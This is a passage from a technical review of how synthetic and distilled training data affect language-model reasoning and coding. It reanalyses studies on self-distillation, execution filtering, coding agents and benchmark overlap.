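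Answer length could also explain the lower scores. Alpaca-style answers are short, and a student that learns to answer briefly does less computation on each problem. This would also lower scores most on the hardest problems, leave multiple-choice scores intact and disappear after some training on the student's own longer answers. Training on short worked solutions had also lowered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's mathematics scores. But habit didn't account for the entire loss. With 64 tries per olympiad problem, a Qwen student trained on Llama's answers came closer to its former pass@k but didn't reach it.

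### When the student's own text does harm

Unfamiliar style is not the whole problem, because a student's scores can also fall when it trains on its own text. The student learned safely from its own text in the May experiments. But in the TESSY experiments, self-distillation, in which the student wrote every training token, lowered Qwen3-8B from 55.1 to 51.5 on LiveCodeBench-V5 and from 18.8 to 14.2 on OJBench.

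In the May experiments, the student answered the prompts as usual, but for self-distillation, Huang and colleagues first had the teacher write a reference answer. The student then wrote its reasoning and answer with access to that reference.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated this difference with the same student, Qwen3-8B. The model solved 935 mathematics problems twice, once normally and once after being shown the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained one copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, the original model scored 95.2, the copy trained on normal traces 95.1, and the copy trained on traces written after seeing the answer 78.9. The gap was 27 points on AIME problems and about 9 on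 two programming tests, but it disappeared on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA.

The answer-aware traces were somewhat shorter, but training on normal traces cut to the same length still gave a score of 95.0. Seeing the answer did little harm by itself. When either of two neutral instructions replaced the request to reason towards the answer, the scores were 93.7 and 94.3. The student copied a habit of announcing a result and then justifying it. In 47% of the answer-aware traces, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the normal ones. Training on only those early-answer traces gave a score of 64.2, which rose to 88.8 when the line that first gave the answer was deleted from each. A student with this habit rambles when it has no answer to start from. It wrote longer solutions than the copy trained on normal traces and failed to finish 7.4%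 of the problems, compared with 0.4%.

This probably explains most of the conflict, since the harmful self-distillation in TESSY closely resembles the harmful condition here. Even so, training on its own text can sometimes lower a student's scores. The R1-distilled Llama model, which self-distillation damaged badly in the TESSY experiments, also fell from 77.8 to 65.8 on MATH-500 in a single run with its own normally written traces.

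A model also expresses less doubt when it can see the answer as it writes. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counted ten markers of doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", in the output of a 7B model distilled from R1. The model used them about 180 times per response when it worked alone and 9 times when it could see a full solution. Training it on 800 of its unaided responses lowered its 2024 AIME score from 54.8 to 51.0. Training it on 800 guided responses, all of them correct, lowered the score to 20.2. The guided responses were about a sixth as long, so the larger drop could be due to their length, the missing doubt or both. In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten markers during reinforcement learning, and the model again did worse, though by less.

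If that is right, TESSY works for a slightly different reason from the one its designers give. They class "wait" as a style token with no bearing on the task, but the word is part of the method for a model that uses it to go back and check its work. TESSY lets the student write such words, so the student may keep its own signals for when to recheck a step, in the places where it would naturally use them. The style explanation holds up best if "style" includes these working habits, because tone and vocabulary alone don't explain the results for the pirate answers or self-distillation.

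### Rewriting traces to suit the student

A developer can also have a stronger model correct the student's own attempts. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of this on the same 34,000 problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student. Reward models, which score the quality of a solution, gave higher scores to the solutions that GPT-5.2 had written or corrected. The table gives the student's average score on five mathematics tests after training on each set of solutions, with ordinary fine-tuning and with a variant called dynamic fine-tuning.

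| Training solutions | Perplexity for the student | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own correct solutions | 1.52 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| The same, corrected by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Written by GPT-5.2 from scratch | 2.69 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| Corrected by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.78 | | 38.2 |
| Corrected by a 72B Qwen model in the student's style | 1.46 | | 39.1 |

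Qian and colleagues conclude that a stronger model's corrections help when they keep to the student's way of writing, and that otherwise the harm from adapting to a new style outweighs the benefit. Training on corrections in the student's style did give the best scores. The claim that training on GPT-5.2's own solutions helps less than training on the student's rests largely on results from dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student currently gives that token. A token with a probability of 1% therefore counts for very little, so the method favours text the student already finds likely. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-5.2's solutions gave slightly better results than the student's own.

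The researchers also use perplexity to measure that harm, in contrast to the May experiments. In the first three rows, higher perplexity goes with lower scores under dynamic fine-tuning. But GPT-5.2's two sets of corrections differ by only 0.07 in perplexity and still lead to scores four points apart. Training on the better set also gives a higher score than training on the student's own solutions, even though its perplexity is higher. High perplexity may be a rough warning sign, but it is a poor guide to which traces will teach best.

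Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, rewrote reasoning traces for questions whose answers are spread across several supplied passages. Their student, Qwen3-8B, first drafted its own reasoning. A second model then revised the drafts that had reached the right answer and used the right answer to repair the others. Next, an untrained copy of the student tried to answer the question from each version. Among the versions that led it to the right answer, the one that gave it the highest confidence became the training target.

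After training on questions from the MuSiQue dataset, the student's score rose from 34.2% to 58.4% on MuSiQue and from 51.6% to 68.6% on 2Wiki, a similar test that it hadn't trained on. Training on bare answers raised the MuSiQue score nearly as much, to 56.2%, but lowered the 2Wiki score to 47.9%. The 2Wiki gain depended largely on the student's draft. When the rewriting model worked from the passages without seeing the draft, the trained student scored 48.3% on 2Wiki, below the untrained one.

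Answer-aware repairs did a lot of harm in the mathematics experiments, but they helped in this method. Replacing them with the original targets lowered the 2Wiki score by six points. The task may explain the difference. The passages already contain the facts, and the trace only has to connect them, whereas a mathematics student has to find a result that it can't look up.

On-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher only grades each token, avoids foreign text altogether.

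### The strongest teacher and the weakest student

A stronger teacher can also raise a student's scores by less than a weaker teacher does. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had three large models answer the same roughly 9,600 questions about long documents, then trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each model's reasoning traces and answers. They tested the students on CL-bench, where a model must apply rules and facts from a document it has just read, and a task is solved only if the response meets every requirement on a checklist. The untrained student scored 13.7.

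| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Share of gap closed | Teacher's typical reasoning length (tokens) | Student's typical reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 85% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 89% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 45% | 3,764 | 4,109 |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest of the three teachers but produced the weakest student, though only by a tenth of a point. Each student learned to reason for about as long as its teacher did, which may explain the result, because a 35B model can't accomplish as much in a short trace as Kimi-K3 can.

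Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the model plays a gruff neighbour helping to install a doorbell, with instructions to brush off personal questions. The user says they have lost a screw and asks whether the neighbour has one at home. Both teachers, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, respond correctly. The student trained on Kimi-K3's answers produced 155 tokens of reasoning, which dealt with the screw but missed that the question was partly personal. The student trained on Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers identified this after going through the instructions one at a time, in 408 tokens of reasoning.

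Qwen3.8-2.4T comes from the same family as the student, so its traces may also have been the most familiar in style, and three teachers are too few to separate the effect of style from that of length. The choice of teacher also mattered beyond CL-bench. The student taught by GLM-5.2 improved from 85.7 to 90.3 on LiveCodeBench-V6, a test of contest programming, but fell below the untrained model on all five instruction-following tests, by nine points or more on three of them. A round of reinforcement learning removed some of the disadvantage, bringing the students taught by GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T to 24.5 and 24.6 on CL-bench.

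### Students that stop reasoning

Training on text with no reasoning in it can affect a reasoning model more drastically. Developers get this kind of text from closed models that hide their traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with LoRA on chemistry questions, using responses that gave a short explanation and an answer but no separate trace. They then measured how often each model still produced a valid trace, meaning one that is complete, not empty and clearly separate from the final answer.

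With its default format, Qwen3-8B stopped producing valid reasoning traces on chemistry questions, while its chemistry score kept rising. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it produced valid traces 60% of the time and its accuracy fell to 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it reasoned, which implies that it got only about half of the remaining problems right. The student could still reason well but did so less consistently. A developer who looked only at the chemistry score would have missed this. The percentages are rough because each test used 256 questions and the results average two training runs.

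Developers can represent the missing trace as an empty block or leave the block out, and this small formatting choice had a large effect. Qwen3-8B kept its reasoning better when the block was absent, and two of the other models kept theirs better when it was present. In each case, the better format was the opposite of the model's default. The most reliable low-effort remedy was to include the empty block and mask it, so that the loss never trained the student to write nothing there. Such a difference in what the loss covers may also explain why the Qwen3 students in the other May experiments could learn chat answers without reasoning and still reason afterwards.

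Twist and colleagues also tried adding the missing reasoning traces, using GPT-5-mini as the teacher to write them. Training on these traces preserved the reasoning of Qwen3-8B and the R1-distilled Llama model very well. But Olmo-3-7B then produced valid traces on only 22% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 45% to 80% after training on answers without traces.

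## How synthetic code data is made, checked and used

Developers can run a teacher's programs to find and remove many of its mistakes before training the student. Checking the final number in a mathematics problem this way requires a known answer, but a programming task needs only tests, such as "given 'hello' and 'll', the function must return 1", and a model can write those too. Developers can therefore have models invent and solve large numbers of tasks, then keep only the programs that run and pass their tests, a step called execution filtering.

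Filtering removes faulty programs but doesn't fix an unsuitable style, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the drops in performance Huang and colleagues saw when they trained Qwen3-8B on programming outputs from GPT-OSS-120B.

### From a seed function to a training example

Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, printed examples from every stage of their pipeline. They had the student write all of the data itself, but the steps are much the same with a separate teacher. One example went as follows:

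1. **Seed.** The researchers collected about 5 million documented Python functions from public code. They kept 250,000, dropping functions that failed a type check, returned nothing, matched a benchmark problem, had poor documentation or nearly duplicated another function. One seed splits a line of text at its first space.
2. **Concepts.** The model listed the ideas in the seed: string manipulation, string delimiting, list slicing and exception handling.
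3. **New task.** From these ideas, the model wrote a new task. The program must split a string into non-empty pieces at a given delimiter, without using Python's own split method, and raise an error if the string or the delimiter is empty.
4. **Candidate solutions.** The model wrote several answers to each task. The printed one reads the string one character at a time and starts a new piece whenever the character equals the delimiter.
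5. **Tests.** The model wrote tests to go with each answer. Here, one test splits "apple#banana#cherry#date" at "#" and expects four words. Two more try an empty string and an empty delimiter.
6. **Execution filtering.** Software ran each answer against its tests in an isolated environment, discarded the failures and picked one passing answer per task at random.

The printed answer passes its tests, but it is wrong. It compares single characters with the delimiter, so it can't match a delimiter longer than one character. For example, it returns an empty list when asked to split "a, b" at a comma followed by a space. The tests for empty input are even weaker. They check the wording of an error if one occurs but don't fail if there is no error, so the program would pass even without its check for empty input.

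A second printed example has a mistake in the task itself. The task is to count non-overlapping occurrences, but its description gives the count of "aba" in "abababa" as three, when the correct count is two. The model's solution wrongly counts overlapping matches, but it passes because the test requires an answer of 3. A correct program would return 2 and fail.

How much filtering helps depends on how often such things happen. Suppose a share $p$ of the candidate programs is right, a right program passes its tests with probability $a$, and a wrong one passes with probability $b$. Then

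$$\text{share right after filtering} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If half the programs are right, and the tests pass a fraction $a = 0.8$ of the right programs and $b = 0.2$ of the wrong ones, filtering raises the share of right programs from 50% to 80%. If weak tests raise $b$ to 0.6, the share rises only to 57%. A model that writes both the solution and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both, which raises $b$.

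Tests written by people also let mistakes through. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has about 80 times as many tests. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 72.6% on HumanEval and 65.9% on HumanEval+, so about 9% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

### Three early ways of making tasks

Three methods from 2023 shaped much of the later work, and developers still use them. Their scores are outdated because the student models were weak by today's standards.

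Evol-Instruct makes existing tasks harder. In *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite about 20,000 simple tasks, using one of five methods each time. It could add a constraint, replace a common requirement with a rarer one, call for more steps of reasoning, include misleading faulty code, or set stricter limits on time or memory. The string-splitting task, for example, might become one where the program must ignore delimiters inside quotation marks. The researchers repeated the rewriting until the student's score on a separate development set fell. GPT-3.5 also wrote the solutions. Training on the resulting 78,000 examples raised the HumanEval score of StarCoder, a 15B code model, from 33.6% to 57.3%.

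OSS-Instruct generates tasks from snippets of real code. Luo and colleagues had started from simple tasks that all came from 21 seed tasks, and the Magicoder researchers expected data grown from so few seeds to lack variety. They instead took up to 15 consecutive lines from each of 80,000 public files and asked ChatGPT to invent and solve a problem inspired by them. For example, from a single shell command that ran a script called "makeErrorFile", ChatGPT produced a task to write a Python program that generates an error file from a dataset. Training on 75,000 such examples raised CodeLlama-Python 7B's score on HumanEval from 37.8% to 60.4%. Training on comments and functions taken directly from public projects made the student model worse, so turning the code into tasks with answers seems to have mattered.

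Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, used execution filtering to make training data for Meta's Code Llama, a family of code models built on Llama 2. They had Llama 2 70B write 62,000 interview-style questions and removed duplicates, leaving 52,000. For each question, Code Llama 7B wrote tests and ten solutions, and the researchers kept the first solution that passed. Only about 14,000 questions, or 27%, had one. The others were presumably too hard for the 7B model or had faulty tests, so filtering probably left a larger share of easy tasks.

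Adding this data to the 13B model's fine-tuning raised its MBPP score from 20.4% to 40.2% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Most of that gain came from better formatting, because the test required the model to put its program between two special tags, which it sometimes failed to do without the new data. With three solved examples in the prompt, the score rose only from 46.2% to 49.4%. The 7B model's score without examples hardly changed, going from 37.6% to 37.4%.

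### A model's own programs and a stronger teacher's

The WizardCoder and Magicoder students may have gained from their teacher's greater skill, or just from practice on a large set of well-formed exercises. To separate these explanations, SelfCodeAlign had five base models each generate and filter a dataset from the same 37,000 seed functions, then fine-tuned the models on their own data and on one another's. Each column of the table shows one student's HumanEval+ scores, with the score before fine-tuning in the first row and the scores after it below.

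| Training data | StarCoder2-3B | Llama-3-8B | StarCoder2-15B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | CodeQwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 29.3 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| By StarCoder2-3B | 35.4 | | | | 48.8 |
| By Llama-3-8B | 34.1 | 42.7 | | | 54.9 |
| By StarCoder2-15B | 39.0 | 40.2 | 55.5 | | 56.1 |
| By DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 59.1 |
| By CodeQwen1.5-7B | 40.2 | 43.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 65.2 |

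Every model improved by 8 to 21 points after fine-tuning on data it had generated. The gains can't have come from a stronger model, because no other model took part. The only outside help was the seed code, 21 worked examples for the prompts, and the results of running the programs, so the training seems mostly to have drawn out ability the models already had.

A teacher did help when it was much stronger than the student. StarCoder2-3B scored 35.4 on HumanEval+ after training on its own data and 42.1 after training on data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. When student and teacher were about equal, the student did better with its own data. CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B started within about a point of each other, and each finished several points higher after training on its own programs than on the other's. Smaller differences in the table mean little, because HumanEval+ has only 164 problems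 and each is worth 0.6 points. The researchers also used a higher learning rate for data from other models because they found that this worked best.

In a larger run with 74,000 examples, CodeQwen1.5-7B scored 67.1 after training on its own answers and 65.9 after training on GPT-4o's answers to the same tasks. The difference is two problems, and only CodeQwen's answers had been filtered by execution, so the result is weak support for Wei and colleagues' claim that their method beats distillation. In the smaller run, training on passing answers gave 65.2, compared with 61.6 for randomly chosen ones. If filtering had improved the GPT-4o result by a similar amount, it would have been the higher of the two. The results suggest that a student's own filtered programs can be about as useful for training as unfiltered ones from a much stronger model.

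The researchers also trained CodeQwen only on programs that had failed their tests. Its score still rose from 45.7 to 57.9, about 63% of the gain from training on passing programs. Some of the failed programs were probably correct but had faulty tests, yet much of what the model learned seems not to have depended on correct code. Li and colleagues found something similar with reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers.

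### Execution filtering at a larger scale

By 2025, public datasets had become much larger. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used 25,443 contest problems and 1.43 million tasks made with OSS-Instruct as seeds. A model then either rewrote a seed using one of the Evol-Instruct methods or wrote new tasks after seeing several seeds. This produced nearly 9 million tasks, of which about 5 million remained after cleaning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote a solution and ten tests for each.

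A 7B Qwen2.5-Coder base model fine-tuned on this data scored 39.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.3% for Qwen's own fine-tuned version. On HumanEval, they scored almost the same, 87.8% and 88.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the LiveCodeBench scores were 24.1% with the new data and 19.2% for Meta's version. These results show that public synthetic data can compete with a company's own post-training. Ahmad and colleagues didn't report scores for the base models before fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much the models improved.

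Execution filtering added very little here. The researchers trained the 7B Qwen model on different selections of 500,000 examples:

| Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| Failed all tests | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| Passed all tests | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| Top marks from a model acting as judge | 80.5 | 71.4 |

Choosing only passing programs raised the HumanEval+ score by 0.6 points, or one problem, compared with 3.6 points in the SelfCodeAlign experiment. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the 32B teacher made fewer mistakes, so there were fewer failing programs to remove. In the random selection, 72% of programs passed, compared with 24% of CodeQwen's answers.

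Ahmad and colleagues suggest another reason. They had only one solution per task, so they discarded the task whenever its solution failed, even if the solution was right and the test was wrong. With several solutions per task, a developer can drop the failures and often still keep the task. The judge may have done better because a faulty test didn't count against a good solution, although the judge was the same model that had written the solutions and tended to rate them highly.

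### Agents that edit repositories

Much programming work involves changing a large existing project, or repository, rather than writing one short function. SWE-bench Verified tests this with 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. For each report, an agent (a model that can read files, edit them and run commands) must change the code so that the failing tests pass without breaking others. Such agents are trained on trajectories, which are full records of the model's reasoning, its actions and the output of its tools.

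Creating tasks of this kind usually means planting a bug in a project with good tests. In *SERA* (January 2026), Shen, Tormoen and colleagues found a way to do without the tests. They picked a function at random, told the teacher model that the function had a certain kind of problem, and let the model make a change. The teacher then wrote a description of the change as a pull request, the format programmers use to propose edits to a project. In a second attempt, the teacher was given only this description and tried to make the same change. To check the result, the researchers measured the share of changed lines in the first attempt that also appeared in the second. If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, the score was 0.6.

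The student, Qwen3-32B, solved 24.4% of the test tasks before training and 49.5% after training on about 25,000 trajectories from GLM-4.6. The teacher, GLM-4.6, solved 60.8%, so training closed 69% of the initial gap between the two models. With the smaller GLM-4.5-Air as teacher, 400 trajectories raised the student's score to 33.5%, and 16,000 raised it to 46.6%.

Stricter checking made no clear difference. Students trained on trajectories with a line score of zero did about as well as those trained on perfect matches, in sets of up to 7,400 trajectories. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a failed attempt shows a student how to navigate a project and turn an intention into an edit. They add that correct code may matter more once a student has learned these skills. The check measured agreement with the teacher's first attempt, which could be wrong, so this experiment is weaker evidence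 about filtering with real tests.

The choice of teacher mattered much more. Shen and colleagues report that GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform similarly on SWE-bench Verified. But after training on just under 5,000 trajectories from a single teacher, the student reached 38.5% with GLM-4.5-Air, a gain of 14 points, and 30.0% with Claude, a gain of less than 6. The researchers attribute the difference partly to GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning.

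To test this, they removed the reasoning from 4,200 of GLM's trajectories, leaving only the actions. The student's score fell from 41% to 23%, slightly below its score before any training. The 41% is an average over three runs and they give no spread for the 23%, but the 18-point drop is far larger than the usual variation of one to three points. The score may have fallen so far because the student had no reasoning to learn from, or because it stopped producing reasoning of its own, as Qwen3-8B did when Twist and colleagues trained it on answers without traces. Either way, a teacher whose developer hides its reasoning is a poor source of trajectories.

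Shen and colleagues tested their model only on SWE-bench Verified. When they used the model for their own programming in a different tool, it worked well but kept calling a "submit" command that existed only in its training environment.

### A smaller experiment with no clear gain

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, November 2026) reported a less encouraging result. An 8B student learned from a 27B teacher's attempts to repair faults in small repositories, using only attempts that tests had confirmed as successful. Schröder chose the analysis in advance. The student solved an average of 23 of 46 test tasks over three runs, compared with 20 for the same model before this training. It did better on 18 tasks, worse on 12 and equally well on 16. If the training made no difference, a result at least this good would still occur 18% of the time (p = 0.18).

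This doesn't show that the training failed. The two models differed on 30 tasks, and the student won 18 of them, two short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 95% interval for the change in score ran from a loss of 6.5 percentage points to a gain of 18.8. The nine-point gain that Shen and colleagues saw from their first 400 trajectories is well within that range.

The training set was also small and excluded the longer repairs. Schröder dropped every trajectory over 16,384 tokens, which removed 130 of the teacher's 262 successful attempts. The protocol's main setting turned off the student's reasoning. SERA's 32B student had more capacity, far more data and full reasoning traces, any of which could help explain the different outcomes.

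The result also depended on which of the teacher's actions the student was trained to predict. The version that solved 23 tasks was trained to predict only the file edits. Another version, trained on the same data to predict every action, solved 16.3, fewer than the untrained model. Even when a repair has been checked and works, some of the steps that led to it may not be worth copying.

### Overlap between training tasks and tests

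A student's score can also rise because its training data contained the test problems or similar ones. When CodeLlama-Python 7B rose from 37.8% to 60.4% on HumanEval, it solved about 37 more of the 164 problems. Direct copying could explain that whole gain only if the training data contained at least 37 of the test problems in a usable form.

The Magicoder researchers searched their data for text from HumanEval and four other test sets, and found only nine examples to remove. Their seeds came from code that others had already cleaned in the same way. The wording of their tasks was also less similar to HumanEval's than that of tasks from two other methods, including a public version of Evol-Instruct. Their student scored 60.4% on HumanEval, against 48.2% for a WizardCoder model built on the same base. If overlap were the main cause of the gains, we would expect the WizardCoder model to score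 higher.

Searches like these can miss a problem that a model has reworded, and these pipelines reword problems. Ahmad and colleagues took their seed problems from contest sites such as LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and LiveCodeBench takes its problems from the same three. Ahmad and colleagues removed tasks that shared sequences of words with the tests, but a rewritten task could keep the idea of a test problem and change the wording. Their LiveCodeBench scores are averages over all dates, so it is hard to tell how much any such overlap affected them.

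Comparing scores by problem date helps show whether a model improved by remembering old problems. On LiveCodeBench problems published from May 2023 onwards, training CodeQwen1.5-7B on data it generated itself raised its score from 21.8% to 23.4%. On those from September 2023 onwards, its score rose from 19.3% to 22.4%. The gain was larger on the newer problems, whereas remembering old ones should have made it smaller.

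The same training raised the model's score by 21 points on HumanEval+, but by only 4 points on writing whole classes and less than one point on editing existing code. The training tasks were mostly short, self-contained Python exercises, much like those in HumanEval. The student can benefit from that similarity without having seen any of the test problems, so a large gain on HumanEval is a poor predictor of gains on other kinds of programming.

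For agents, the training data and the test can draw on the same project. Shen and colleagues also trained specialised students on 8,000 trajectories from one repository that appears in the test. One student was trained on Django, a web framework that supplies 231 of the 500 test tasks. It solved 52.2% of those tasks, and its teacher solved 51.2%. The researchers say that the training data contained no information about the test problems or their solutions. But they used five versions of Django from across the period that the test covers, and a later version would normally include the fixes for earlier problems, so the student may have seen some of the repaired code. Such familiarity is useful to a company that wants a model to know its own code, but it makes the score a weaker measure of general skill.

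Reusing a test can mislead even when none of its problems leak into the training data. In a separate experiment, Schröder trained a 4B model to predict what short programs in the language Lua would print, using the real output as the answer. The test was 889 programs that the model had got wrong when he chose them. After one round of training, its score rose from 12 to an average of about 115. On 2,340 new programs that he hadn't selected this way, the same round raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. When a model starts with almost no right answers, it has few to lose, so any change in its answers tends to look like progress. Two further rounds, with more data, raised accuracy on the new programs to 13.8% and then 16.7%.

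## Code-specialised and general models given the same synthetic data

Most of the students in the synthetic-code experiments were code-specialised models, pretrained mostly on source code. A developer could instead fine-tune a general model, pretrained on mixed text, on the same programs. There is a plausible argument for each kind of model gaining more.

A code-specialised model could gain less than a general one from the same synthetic data. It has already read millions of programs, so another exercise on splitting strings teaches it little, and it makes fewer mistakes that training could correct. But it could also gain more, because a model has to follow a solution to learn anything general from it. Results in mathematics offer some support for this second possibility. Ye and colleagues trained an older model and a newer one with better pretraining on the same 800 worked solutions, and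 the newer model's score rose at least five times as much.

Both predictions could hold, on different tests. Suppose a general model solves 30 of 60 easy problems and none of 40 hard ones, while a specialised model solves 55 easy problems and 5 hard ones. After training on the same data, the general model solves 50 easy problems and 1 hard one, and the specialised model solves 57 easy problems and 15 hard ones. The general model would then gain ten times as much as the specialised model on a test of the easy problems, but only a tenth as much on a test of the hard ones.

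Points gained also depend on how much room a model has to improve. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of its failures the training removed:

$$\text{share of failures removed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 80% to 90% halves its failures, while one that improves from 20% to 30% cuts them by an eighth.

### Gemini's solutions in place of human ones

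Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, fine-tuned four chat models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-specialised family from Alibaba, and two sizes of Llama-3.2, a general family from Meta. The training problems came from MBPP and two harder collections, APPS and CodeContests, with a separate run for each collection.

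One copy of each student was trained on human solutions. For the other copy's training set, Google's Gemini-2.0-flash tried each problem up to five times, and its program replaced the human solution only if it passed all the tests. The table lists pass@1 for the copy trained on human solutions first and the copy trained on the Gemini set second.

| Student | APPS | CodeContests | MBPP | Mean gain |
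|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.8 → 6.4 | 4.1 → 4.9 | 23.4 → 29.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 8.6 → 14.4 | 3.3 → 11.5 | 44.6 → 50.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.4 → 13.4 | 10.7 → 15.6 | 37.8 → 39.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 13.4 → 22.4 | 7.4 → 12.3 | 50.0 → 56.0 | 6.6 |

The coder models gained 6.7 points on average and the general models 3.2. These gains were 31% and 22% of the starting averages, and they removed 8% and 4% of failures. The coder models are ahead on all three measures, so extra room to improve can't explain their lead. The results were similar on a finer measure, the average share of tests that each program passes, with gains of 7.1 and 3.7 points.

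The coder models' lead is not uniform across the six pairings. On CodeContests, which has only 122 test problems, the two 3B models each solved six more than before. On MBPP, the smaller coder model solved 30 more problems and the smaller Llama 28 more. The lead therefore comes from the other four pairings, and Kuang and colleagues ran each pairing only once.

The paper's summary gives a much larger average gain for the coder models, 15.1 points. This must be an error, because neither coder model gained more than nine points on any of the three collections. The paper also tested four ways of improving the human solutions without a teacher model, and its averages for the coder models are too high there too. The averages for the general models all match the detailed results.

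| Change to the training data | General models | Coder models, recomputed | Coder models, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's solutions | 3.2 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Only the fifth most consistent in style | 2.5 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Code tidied automatically | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Faulty programs removed | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Reworded copies added | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Kuang and colleagues conclude from the printed figures that the coder models are "consistently more sensitive" to changes in the data. The recomputed averages don't support "consistently". Tidying the code helped both families equally, and selecting a fifth of the solutions helped the general models about twice as much as the coder models. The general models also gained more in three of the four combinations of selection with another method.

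A similar error affects the later claim that coder models benefit more from combining methods. For each combination, Kuang and colleagues divided the number of problems it solved by the number that at least one of its two methods had solved alone. They report 79% for coder models and 61% for general ones, but their detailed results give 79% and 73%.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of these errors. Every gain here is relative to a student fine-tuned on human solutions, and the paper gives no scores for the chat models before fine-tuning. Ahmad and colleagues tested the same four chat models on MBPP and reported 40.2 and 57.1 for the Llama models and 69.2 and 73.6 for the coder models. These scores are 11 to 19 points higher than the table's scores after training on Gemini's solutions. The two groups may have used different versions of the test and different prompts, so the gap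 doesn't prove that fine-tuning lowered the scores. But it is large enough that fine-tuning on either set of solutions may have made the students worse, with Gemini's programs lowering their scores less than the human ones.

The selection result fits that reading. Both Llama models scored about five or six points higher on MBPP when trained on only a fifth of the data, about 75 solutions instead of 374. The selected solutions may have been better, but training on less text may also have made the models lose less of what they had learned before. If fine-tuning did cause such losses, the coder models' larger gains could mean either that they learned more from Gemini or that training on the human solutions had hurt them more.

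### phi-2 and CodeGemma

Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, reported scores for the models before fine-tuning. The general student was phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, and the code-specialised one was Google's CodeGemma-2B. The teacher, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote reasoning, programs and tests for each task, and they kept only examples with a program that passed the tests. They trained both students with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the original weights.

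| Training data | phi-2, HumanEval | CodeGemma, HumanEval | phi-2, MBPP | CodeGemma, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 23.2 | 62.7 | 55.6 |
| LeetCode problems | 47.6 | 31.1 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 5,000 synthetic examples | 54.3 | 33.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| 25,000 synthetic examples | 56.1 | 37.8 | 65.6 | 62.4 |
| Share of failures removed by 25,000 | 19% | 19% | 8% | 15% |

On HumanEval, the specialised model, CodeGemma, gained 14.6 points and the general model gained 10.4, a difference of seven problems. But CodeGemma started much lower, and the training removed the same share of each model's failures. On MBPP, CodeGemma improved more by this measure, with 15% of its failures removed against 8% for the general model. The gap narrows to 11% against 8% on MBPP+, which has stricter tests.

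On HumanEval, which model gained more from the synthetic data depends on the baseline. The older, smaller LeetCode dataset raised CodeGemma's score by 7.9 points, more than half of its gain from 25,000 synthetic examples, but raised phi-2's by only 1.9. CodeGemma may have needed some practice at answering in the expected form, which almost any set of worked problems could provide. When the LeetCode-trained models are the baseline, the gain from synthetic data is 8.5 points for phi-2, the general model, and 6.7 for CodeGemma. On MBPP, CodeGemma still gained more against this baseline, 4.7 points compared with 2.6 for phi-2.

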